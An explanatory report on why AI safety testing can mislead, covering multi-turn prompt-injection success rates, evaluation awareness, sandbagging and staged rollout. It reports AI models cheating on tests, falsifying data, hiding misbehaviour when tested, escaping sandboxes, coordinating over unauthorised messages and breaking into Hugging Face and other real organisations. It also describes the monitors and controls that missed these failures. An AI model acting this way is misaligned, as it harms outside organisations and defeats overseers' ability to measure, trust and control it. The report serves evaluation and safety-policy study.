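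Changing a model's settings can greatly affect how well it resists attacks. In a Cisco study, attackers succeeded in 88.3% of conversations with xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast when its reasoning mode was off and in 43.5% when it was on, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*.

Test results can also depend on how the system's instructions are worded. UK AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, but in only 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. A developer that tested only with the clearer instructions would have found an attack rate of 0.4%, while customers who wrote vaguer ones might have seen a rate closer to 12%.

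Developers also build new products on released models. On 29 September, 26 days after Astra's release, OpenAI added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, to the system card. Tests in which a model does one task and stops are weak evidence about an agent that keeps running.

### Single questions and long conversations

Many safety tests send a model one request and grade its reply. Cisco compared this method with conversations in which the attacker could respond to refusals. It tested 15 models from five companies with about 30,000 single requests and 1,456 conversations. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against five of the models.

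| Model | Single request | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

These are success rates for deliberate attacks, so they don't show how often ordinary users get harmful answers. Cisco also sells security products, which gives it a reason to emphasise weaknesses. But the comparison is still useful because it shows that no simple correction turns one column into the other. GPT-5.4 did nine times worse in conversation, while Nova Micro did better.

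Conversations can also become harmful without an attacker. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) cites real cases in which harm developed over weeks or months of contact with a chatbot. Most existing conversation tests last three to ten turns. In the paper's own, much longer tests, open-source models gave safe answers 85–100% of the time at the first turn, but this didn't reliably predict their later behavior.

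On 13 November 2026, Anthropic wrote in a research paper that "a model that handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth" (Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). Business Standard describes one of the paper's examples, in which a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a partner for a widowed relative, and each question looks harmless by itself. Anthropic recommends having another AI model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers. It also warns against relying on refusal rates, because a model that refuses every question about suicide would score well but leave a person in crisis without help.

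The way testers score a conversation affects the result. Anthropic counts a whole conversation as a failure if any reply is inappropriate. For its simulated conversations about mental health, OpenAI reports the share of individual replies that are safe. If 99% of replies are safe and failures are independent, 82% of conversations with 20 replies contain no failure, and 37% of those with 100 replies. The same model could therefore score 99% or 37% depending on the scoring method, and someone comparing two system cards might not notice that the companies had counted different things.

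### Days instead of months

According to the Financial Times report, testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with OpenAI's o3 model in 2025. People involved said the testing had become less thorough and had too few resources. OpenAI responded that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

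Automation helps with existing tests, since a computer can run thousands of them overnight. It helps less when experts must explore an unfamiliar model by hand or design a test for something they have just noticed.

In 2026, outside testers still had little time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that testers often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, and that he expected this to get worse. Apollo had three days to test Astra, less than SecureBio's four working days, and could read the model's reasoning on only two of those three days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blames the companies' bargaining power, saying that evaluators who want access have to accept the terms they are offered.

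### One set of runs, three answers

Testers can have the right model and enough data and still not know what they have measured. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same way.

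METR could score the cheating as failure, leave it out, or score it as success.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. The interval for the middle estimate is wide, from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work, because excluding the cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

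If METR counts cheating as failure, the score measures what the model achieved honestly, but it may understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some tasks properly if it had not found a shortcut. Counting cheating as success may suit someone worried about attackers, who don't care about rules, but many of the shortcuts worked only because of flaws in the test. The cheating is also evidence about the model's behaviour, however METR scores it.

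METR didn't consider any of the figures robust. It still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, mainly because of other test scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI progress. That conclusion may well be right, but METR's own measurement contributed little to it. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours" and "not at the Critical threshold" would probably assume the number supported the conclusion.

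### When a model recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters most for behaviour tests, which depend on the model acting as it would in real use.

Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They had a separate copy of the model read each transcript and judge whether it came from a test. They also searched the tested model's reasoning for statements that someone was evaluating it, and for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how the model will be graded or monitored.

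| Source of the transcripts | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an evaluation | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests of whether the model schemes | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests of whether it cheats to get a good score | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

In the tests for cheating, the separate copy identified every transcript as a test, but the tested model wrote that it was being tested in only 1.2% of cases. The tested model may have noticed more often without writing it down. But the copy was asked directly, and a model working on a task may not consider whether it is being tested. The true rate of awareness could be almost anywhere between 1.2% and 100%.

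The figures for newer models are high even by the stricter measure. Apollo found that Astra's reasoning expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same effort level. At Astra's highest effort level, the rate was 50.6%.

If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, test results can understate how often it misbehaves at other times. As a rough calculation, suppose such a model misbehaves in 0.2% of test runs overall. If it recognises a share *a* of the runs as tests, it misbehaves in 0.2% / (1 − *a*) of the others.

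| Share of tests the model recognises | Misbehaviour when it doesn't |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2% |
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 2% |
| 99% | 20% |

If models always said when they suspected a test, recognising half of the tests would only double the estimate. The larger errors come from tests that models recognise without testers being able to tell. The assumption that a model always behaves well when it recognises a test is also pessimistic, since a model that isn't concealing bad behaviour would act the same whether or not it recognised the test.

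In a simulated research task run by Apollo, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo believed that these low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about whether Astra was aligned, because Astra showed so much awareness of being tested and Apollo had so little time to test it.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra often considered that UK AISI's hacking exercises might be simulated, and it may have attacked outside targets only because it thought they weren't real, though UK AISI couldn't yet tell whether that was the reason. This explanation would be only partly reassuring, because models sometimes mistake real targets for simulated ones. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real organisation's machine, believing it was part of an exercise, according to SC Media's *Anthropic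 finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*.

Capability tests can also mislead, because a model could *sandbag*, or deliberately do badly, to seem less dangerous. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic considers this possible and thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag without its monitors detecting it, though only when testers told it to try.

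Researchers disagree about how bad this problem is. Dan Selsam of OpenAI has written that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they think nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks to pursue very long-term goals. Both could be right, since Selsam is describing a trend and Mallen is describing current models.

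### Tests built from real use

One remedy is to make tests out of real conversations. Williams and colleagues take users' conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next reply, and AI graders count how often it misbehaves. After the release, the same graders examine real conversations so the developer can check how accurate the test's forecast was, which is done for very few safety tests.

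The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult past prompts, were correct in 7 of 13. Most of the method's forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

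For GPT-5.4, though, a simpler forecast did nearly as well as the new method. It assumed that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the last one. The new method gave a better estimate for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but it was no more accurate on average. The rate changed substantially for 11 of the 20 kinds, and the new method did better on 8 of those, which are the cases a developer most needs to know about.

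The largest error was an underestimate, which is the dangerous kind. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute the error to differences between their simulation and the real system. They estimate that with a perfect simulation the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

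The method makes tests harder to recognise. GPT-5.2 mentioned being evaluated in 0.007% of simulated conversations, comparable to the 0.018% in real ones. Tests of agents are harder to disguise because the simulation must also imitate the files, websites and other tools that agents use. When OpenAI simulated 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra, the model's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

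In that simulation, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra 34 times and by GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol on the tasks where neither model showed awareness. This is better evidence than Apollo's low rate alone, but the comparison excludes only tasks where a model put its awareness into words. OpenAI also warns that its employees' tasks differ from those of its customers.

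Past conversations can't include uses of a tool that doesn't exist yet, and like any sample, they will probably miss the rarest failures. Developers therefore still need tests that look for severe failures directly.

Outsiders generally can't use the method in full, because companies keep their users' conversations private. Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models behaved better about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

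### Results with and without safeguards

Another remedy is to test a model both with and without its safeguards and publish both results. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with four older models. The researchers asked the models questions about dangerous chemistry, then turned the questions into harmful requests to see which models would comply.

| Model | Correct answers | Harmful requests it complied with |
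|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 are similar in the first column, and o1 and Gemini are similar in the second. But o1 would be much more dangerous than Gemini if its safeguards failed. Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used the questions as a stand-in. They present the exercise as an illustration rather than a formal assessment.

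SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release, but it tested the full set of biological safeguards only after the model's limited release. The model refused 66% of high-risk requests, while the best systems refuse over 90%. From the pre-release tests alone, SecureBio would have learned much more about what the model could do than about how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

### What deeper access can show

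Outside evaluators can also learn more if a company lets them see more than a model's final answers. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let it examine the model's reasoning and answered a checklist of questions about how the model had been trained and tested. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the reasoning helped METR determine that GPT-5 was unlikely to be sandbagging, and OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading.

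METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI model, to be a low-risk improvement on GPT-5, provided there were no critical changes in what the model could access, how it was built or what its training rewarded. Mallen told NPR that it was very difficult to make sure test results reveal much outside the test's specific settings. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI systems, also told NPR he still considers such results among the industry's best evidence about safety.

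In its review of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR was somewhat reassured that the model's cheating and concealment were easy to see and that OpenAI had caught and reported them, which suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. If a later model behaved much better, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to hide its misbehaviour instead of giving it up. The model could pass a behaviour test in either case. METR wrote that the difference is "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm", since doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

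Access comes with restrictions. OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions based on confidential information, though METR did not change its conclusions as a result of OpenAI's review. METR warned readers not to treat its work as robust formal oversight. In September, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to that of employees. They may be able to see what METR could not, but Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic, whose AI tools it promotes to other companies.

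## Risk before release: training, testing and internal use

A test just before release cannot prevent harm that a model has already done. For this reason, METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that testing before public release is an inadequate framework for managing AI risk.

A powerful AI model can endanger outsiders as soon as it exists, unlike cars and toys, which mainly endanger their users and so can sensibly be tested just before they go on sale. Thieves could steal the model's *weights*, the numbers that make it up. An employee could misuse it, perhaps in a version that hadn't learned to refuse harmful requests. The model could also take harmful actions that nobody asked for, during internal use or even during training. METR compared developing such models to working on dangerous pathogens, where researchers must take strong security measures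 long before anyone deploys the technology.

| Danger | When it begins | What stopping achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Once there are weights worth stealing | Little, while the weights still exist |
| Misuse by staff | When staff get access | Ends the danger |
| Harmful action by the model | When the model can act, possibly during training | Ends the danger, but doesn't undo the damage |
| Misuse by customers | At release | Ends the danger, if only the developer holds the weights |

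METR considers training a model much less reversible than releasing it, because a company can withdraw a model from its customers but still has to guard the weights.

METR still thinks testing before release is probably necessary, since it can prevent customers from causing many harms. But it also wanted developers to forecast what a model would be able to do, and not to build one that their protections couldn't handle. At a minimum, it wanted them to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. METR also asked for better security, monitoring of internal use, disclosure of how companies make these decisions, and protection for whistleblowers.

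Analysis can finish before release and still run alongside internal use, which complicates the objection to parallel analysis. In the earlier timeline, the developer reached its conclusion on day 12 and released the model on day 14. If its staff had been using the model since day −30, they had used it for six weeks before the analysis was complete. The developer may have had good grounds for releasing the model but none for using it internally. It needs a separate safety claim for each new exposure, and the first exposure may come during training or testing.

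### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran the models as *agents*, copies that use tools to work through tasks, inside isolated computer environments called sandboxes. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Agents escaped the sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for material that would help them pass the test.

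The dates come mostly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published with it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a message for other agents, which OpenAI had not authorised |
| 26 May | Agents gain internet access that OpenAI did not intend; around this time, one of its teams sees some of this activity |
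| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, and they advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage and starts fixing flaws |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 19 July | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face and informs the company |
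| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

Hugging Face had noticed the attack first. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that about 700 took part in the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on the whole test, and that they then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. OpenAI found that this extra work could not have raised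 their scores, because its own scoring program didn't make the check they were trying to pass.

OpenAI concluded that training had rewarded some forms of cheating and that the agents rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible. OpenAI had also left out protections that its customers' versions include. In later tests, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software cut the tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

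No release gate would have prevented the break-in, because the model behind most of it was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards during development only at the Critical threshold, and OpenAI did not announce until September that any model had reached that threshold.

More testing might not have helped either, because the harm began during the test. OpenAI already had relevant evidence. One of its teams saw warning signs about six weeks before the break-in, and the June alert came two weeks before it. But the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. In terms of the four dates, OpenAI had the evidence before the exposure but drew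 the conclusion afterwards.

OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, though the company had used lessons from the incident to improve its monitors. An alert also does little good if staff let the run continue, as they did in June. OpenAI has since told staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

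The outside investigation provides less evidence about the missed warnings than about the attack. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, which excludes the weeks when the company could most easily have prevented the break-in. The records are also not fully reliable, since according to noze 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed.

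### Other failures in testing and internal use

On 20 July, the day before it disclosed its part in the break-in, OpenAI described an earlier problem with a different model. Staff had been using this model for long, open-ended tasks, including work on a well-known mathematical conjecture. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused access because limited internal use had revealed new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations missed. In one case, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the model posted test results publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub, although OpenAI had told it to keep them private.

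Some of the model's actions looked acceptable individually but together produced something staff would not have approved. OpenAI built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. OpenAI tested it by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. Passing such a test is a sensible condition for restoring access, but it is weak evidence about failures nobody has seen. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* that OpenAI had restored limited internal access by 22 July.

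OpenAI learned something from using the model that it had not learned from testing, so defenders of parallel analysis could cite this case. But learning this way exposed people to risk, including people outside OpenAI when the model posted to a public website. Transformer estimates that OpenAI did not disclose the GitHub incident until at least ten weeks after it happened.

Anthropic had similar trouble. On 30 July, it disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, as the Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, so customers were using it before the company disclosed the breaches. We can't tell from the disclosure date when Anthropic found out about them. In September, the company disclosed the attack by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, about eight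 months after it happened. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) mentions that a Meta model also reached real organisations during an evaluation.

These cases don't show how often tests go wrong, because companies choose what to log and disclose. The Decoder reported that METR has since called on companies to record such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigations. In November, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general as alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

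The law gives outsiders little information about the period before release. California's Senate Bill 53 requires the largest developers to report on the risks of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. The reports go privately to a state office and don't have to meet any minimum standard. Transformer quotes Mackenzie Arnold's view that the Hugging Face break-in apparently wouldn't count as a reportable incident under the laws of California, New York or Illinois.

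### A review before each stage

If exposure to risk begins before release, one response is to review the model earlier. In November 2026, OpenAI described three stages in a model's life: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review before it can advance to each stage. The Safety Advisory Group and the board committee that oversee releases also have roles in this process.

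IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the policy, describes OpenAI's protections during research and internal use. During research, models train without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation. A system called Control Room can cut off further output from a research job within 35 seconds of a stop order. Once staff start using a model, it may have access to more of the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems. Isolation then offers less protection, so OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring. At external deployment, OpenAI also has to deal with misuse and with failures at a much larger scale.

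| Review before | What it has to decide | Evidence it can use | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Whether training and tests can go ahead inside the sandbox | Earlier models and attacks on the sandbox | Isolation, monitoring and a fast stop |
| Internal deployment | Whether staff may use the model, and with what access | Tests of the trained model and its record in research | Alignment and live monitoring |
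| External deployment | Whether customers may use it | All of this, plus experience from internal use | Safeguards against misuse, and monitoring at scale |

Each review can have a narrower scope than the next. For example, a model may be safe enough to train in a sealed environment but not safe enough to connect to the company's code. Evidence from one stage can also inform the next, provided the developer examines it before moving on.

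OpenAI has proposed going further for *reinforcement learning*, the part of training in which the developer scores a model's attempts at tasks. In September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls such safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

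*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, describes the three main parts of the proposed case. The developer must show that training doesn't reward cheating, partly by checking the training tasks and penalising attempts to exploit them. It must use checkpoints from the training run to attack its own sandboxes, and fix any weaknesses it finds. It also needs monitoring that catches nearly all harmful actions, alerts a person and pauses the run before harm occurs. The guidelines recommend storing transcripts so that no person or agent can alter them later. They do not cover internal or external deployment, which need separate arguments.

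### What an early review can rely on

A review before training has less evidence than one before release because the developer can't yet test the trained model. The developer has to argue either that the model could do little damage from inside the sandbox, or that it will resemble earlier models closely enough to predict its behavior.

OpenAI's recent record is a reason for caution about the argument from containment. On 20 September, a model in training got limited internet access through a configuration flaw, even though the company had strengthened its isolation after July. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. It responded quickly this time, which limits the damage a leak can do, but the isolation had still failed.

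The number of agents matters too. Suppose that 1,200 agents each have a 0.1% chance of finding a way out of their sandboxes, independently of one another. The chance that at least one finds it is

1 − 0.999^1,200 ≈ 70%

If the agents can't communicate, about one escapes on average. If they can, the first to escape may show all the others how. A developer that tested its sandbox against a single agent would correctly conclude that this agent was unlikely to escape, but would learn little about the risk of escape in the whole run.

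Predictions from earlier models are limited, like any safety margin, because they depend on estimates of how fast abilities are growing. Predictions of behaviour are even weaker. OpenAI found that severe cases of unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype responsible for most of the break-in. A review that examined the model only at the start of the run could have missed this trend.

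This is a good reason for OpenAI to ask for a safety case before continuing a training run, as well as before starting it. Reviewers could set limits in advance on how often cheating or unauthorised communication may occur, examine a checkpoint after each part of the run, and stop if the model exceeded those limits. This would give them evidence about the actual model while it was only partly trained. But each part of the run would still expose people to whatever the model does before the next check, and testing a checkpoint carries its own risk, as the events in July showed.

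Outsiders may be able to check some of this work. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements for four groups to assess its models during training and internal use. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with access to checkpoints and monitoring records. Apollo will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developer's control, and whether the models tried to do so during internal use. Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models' internal workings.

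Well before customers receive a model, these assessments could test the reasons for thinking it is safe. But none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, as Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Transluce also can't publish results about models that remain internal, so the public may not see an outside assessment of models like the one that broke into Hugging Face.

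### The cost of reviewing earlier

More reviews take time and computing power. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the monitoring OpenAI introduced after the break-in adds about 20% to its computing costs. If a training run needed 20% more computing on the same hardware, it would take 66 days instead of 55. OpenAI acknowledges that its safety cases and demands for stronger evidence slow releases.

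But failures also cause delays. The September halt affected the training and testing of all OpenAI's most capable models and lasted 11 days, the same as the extra time in this example. Hugging Face also had to deal with an attack it had no part in causing.

Rushed work is harder to avoid. Greenblatt's doubts about requirements at the start of internal use apply here, because researchers want a new model as soon as it works and every day of review delays their projects. Several gates could mean several rushed documents, each relying on the one before. When OpenAI paused training in September, it said it would restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). That condition is vague, so managers under pressure to restart could decide too soon that they had met it.

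Supporters of early review can reply that engineers can do much of the work before the model exists. They can attack a sandbox, test the stop mechanism and write the rules for alerts months before a training run, then reuse that work for the next run. Once the model exists, they only have to check what is new about it. A company can also delay only the riskiest access, for example by letting staff try a model for a week before connecting it to the internet.

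This reduces the pressure but doesn't remove it. Someone still has to be willing to keep the model disconnected if the week goes badly, and at an AI company the people waiting for it include those who build the next model. UK AISI is now trying to develop shared technical practices for this earlier period. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that progress has outpaced several existing ways of managing risk, but does not seek to impose requirements on developers.

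## Staged rollout: what limited access can show

A developer can also release a new model to customers in stages. It chooses a first group and sets limits, such as a cap on requests or a ban on certain tools. It watches for failures for a while, then decides whether to widen access. Meanwhile, it keeps the old model running so it can switch customers back to it.

Releasing a model in stages limits the damage from a fault. Suppose a model fails badly once in 10,000 uses, and the developer takes four days to notice and withdraw it. At 100 million uses a day, that means 40,000 failures. If the model gets only 1% of that traffic, there are 400.

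The first stage of a staged rollout is already a release, and the developer has to decide on it before seeing any of its results. That decision still depends on pre-deployment tests and on experience inside the company. The results can only support the later decision to give the model to everyone.

### What changes from one stage to the next

The simplest way to widen access is to add users. If a developer gives a model to a random 1% of its customers, it sees roughly the same mix of people and requests as it would at full release, so finding no safety problems is some evidence that the model will be safe for the other 99%.

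A developer can also start with people it trusts, such as security companies it has vetted, and give the general public access later. This keeps the model away from most attackers at first, but the early record of use then comes from people who are less likely to misuse the model than later users.

A developer can also release the model to everyone but hold back some features. A chatbot that can only talk may later get web access, then permission to run programs. If no problems appear before a feature is added, that is only weak evidence that the model will be safe once it has the feature.

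Rollouts often change several things at once. Going from fifty vetted companies to the public means more users, less trustworthy users and new kinds of request. If something goes wrong, the developer may not know which change caused it.

The developer usually picks the first users and may leave out people who would use the model differently or criticise it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral board choose them instead. This would cover more kinds of use and give auditors less reason to fear losing access for publishing unflattering results.

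### How large the next stage can be

After n uses without a failure, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 3/n with 95% confidence. A next stage of m uses could therefore bring, on average, up to

3m/n

failures. To keep this at or below one, m can be at most n/3. Each stage then adds a third to the total number of uses. A developer that starts with 10,000 clean uses needs about 40 stages to reach a billion, because (4/3)^40 is about 100,000.

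| Size of each stage | Failures it could bring, on average | Stages from 10,000 to one billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| A third of the record so far | 1 | 40 |
| Equal to the record | 3 | 17 |
| Ten times the record | 30 | 5 |
| Everyone at once | 300,000 | 1 |

If each stage lasts a week, 40 stages take about nine months. Anthropic releases a model about every two months, so several newer models would be available before the rollout ended.

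The figures in the middle column are upper limits. If the true failure rate is one in a million, going straight from 10,000 uses to a billion would lead to about 1,000 failures. With small stages, the first failure comes after about a million uses on average, and the developer can stop there if it notices the failure.

For serious harm, even one failure in a stage is too many. If the failure rate is at the 3/n limit, a stage of n/3 uses has a 63% chance of at least one failure. To reduce that chance to 5%, the developer would have to limit each stage to a sixtieth of the record so far, which would take about 700 stages.

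### Adding what the developer already knew

That calculation uses only the record of safe use, but a developer usually has other reasons to think a model is safe, or it would not start the first stage. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) shows how to combine such reasons with the record. The paper is about self-driving vehicles, whose makers often deploy a few at first and add more as long as nothing goes wrong.

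Instead of estimating a failure rate, they calculate the chance that the next stretch of use will pass without a mishap. In the simplest version, the developer first states how confident it is that the system has no fault that could cause the mishap. Call this confidence P. If there is a fault, let x be the chance that the system would have got through the record so far without showing it. For a next stage k times as long as the record, Bayes' theorem gives

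P(no mishap) = (P + (1 − P) × x^(k+1)) / (P + (1 − P) × x)

Nobody knows x, so the developer uses the value that gives the lowest chance of getting through the next stage without a mishap. A fault that often causes mishaps would probably have caused one already, and a fault that extremely rarely does probably won't cause one in the next stage either, so the worst case lies in between. If P is 92% and the next stage is five times as long as the record, the worst x is about 0.7, and the chance of no mishap in that stage is about 95%.

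The table gives the prior confidence P that a developer needs for stages of different sizes.

| Next stage, compared with the record | P needed for a 95% chance of no mishap | P needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| One-fifth as long | 50% | 86% |
| Equally long | 82% | 96% |
| 5 times as long | 92% | 98% |
| 100 times as long | 95% | 99% |

If the next stage of a rollout is as long as the record of safe use so far, that record can raise a developer's confidence from 82% to 95%. If the next stage is a hundred times as long, the developer must have been about 95% confident before the rollout started to reach the same level, so nearly all the evidence of safety has to come from before the release.

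A developer who can defend a P of 92%, meaning 92% confidence that no fault exists, could go from 10,000 uses to a billion in seven stages, with at most a 5% chance of a mishap in each. Bishop and colleagues think such confidence may be plausible for a simple safety device on a vehicle in a factory or mine, but they don't expect it for a car on public roads. It would be at least as hard to defend for a chatbot that answers questions about anything.

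They offer a weaker starting point for complex systems: confidence that the failure rate is below some very small limit. In their example, the developer of a car is 80% confident that it causes at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, and wants a 90% chance of no accident during testing. Each stage can then involve up to three times as much driving as the accident-free total so far. One car could drive for a month, three cars for the next month and nine for the month after. This rule works for about the first 100 car-months, at 10,000 kilometres a month. Beyond that, the risk of accidents at the permitted rate starts to matter, and the developer needs better evidence that the rate is low.

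The allowance is also counted in uses, so growing traffic can exhaust it quickly. Suppose a model handles 1,000 requests a day for ten days without a mishap, and the next stage may cover five times as many requests. Those 50,000 requests would last 50 days at the same traffic, but half a day if the developer opens the model to users who send 100,000 a day. Even steady growth shortens the next stage considerably. Bishop and colleagues calculate that if a factory adds cars to a fleet at a constant rate, a safe year justifies about another year and a half, compared with five years for a fleet that stays the same size.

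### When a safe record misleads

Like the 3/n bound, the method assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. A month of safe use by software companies is poor evidence about use by teenagers. If the developer updates the model, the old record still counts only if the developer can show that the update didn't make the model less safe. A single mishap also erases all the confidence built up so far. This is reasonable for a disaster that should never happen, but it makes the method useless for everyday errors, for which ordinary failure counts work well.

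The logs also have to distinguish between kinds of failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies cases such as a monitor in a self-driving car that can either allow a manoeuvre or intervene. The monitor can fail by intervening for no reason or by missing a danger. If the logs record only that it failed, even an assessor who tries to use them cautiously may become dangerously overconfident. A chatbot's safeguards can similarly block a harmless question or let a dangerous one through. A developer that relies on complaints will mostly hear about the blocked questions, because people who get the dangerous help they wanted don't complain.

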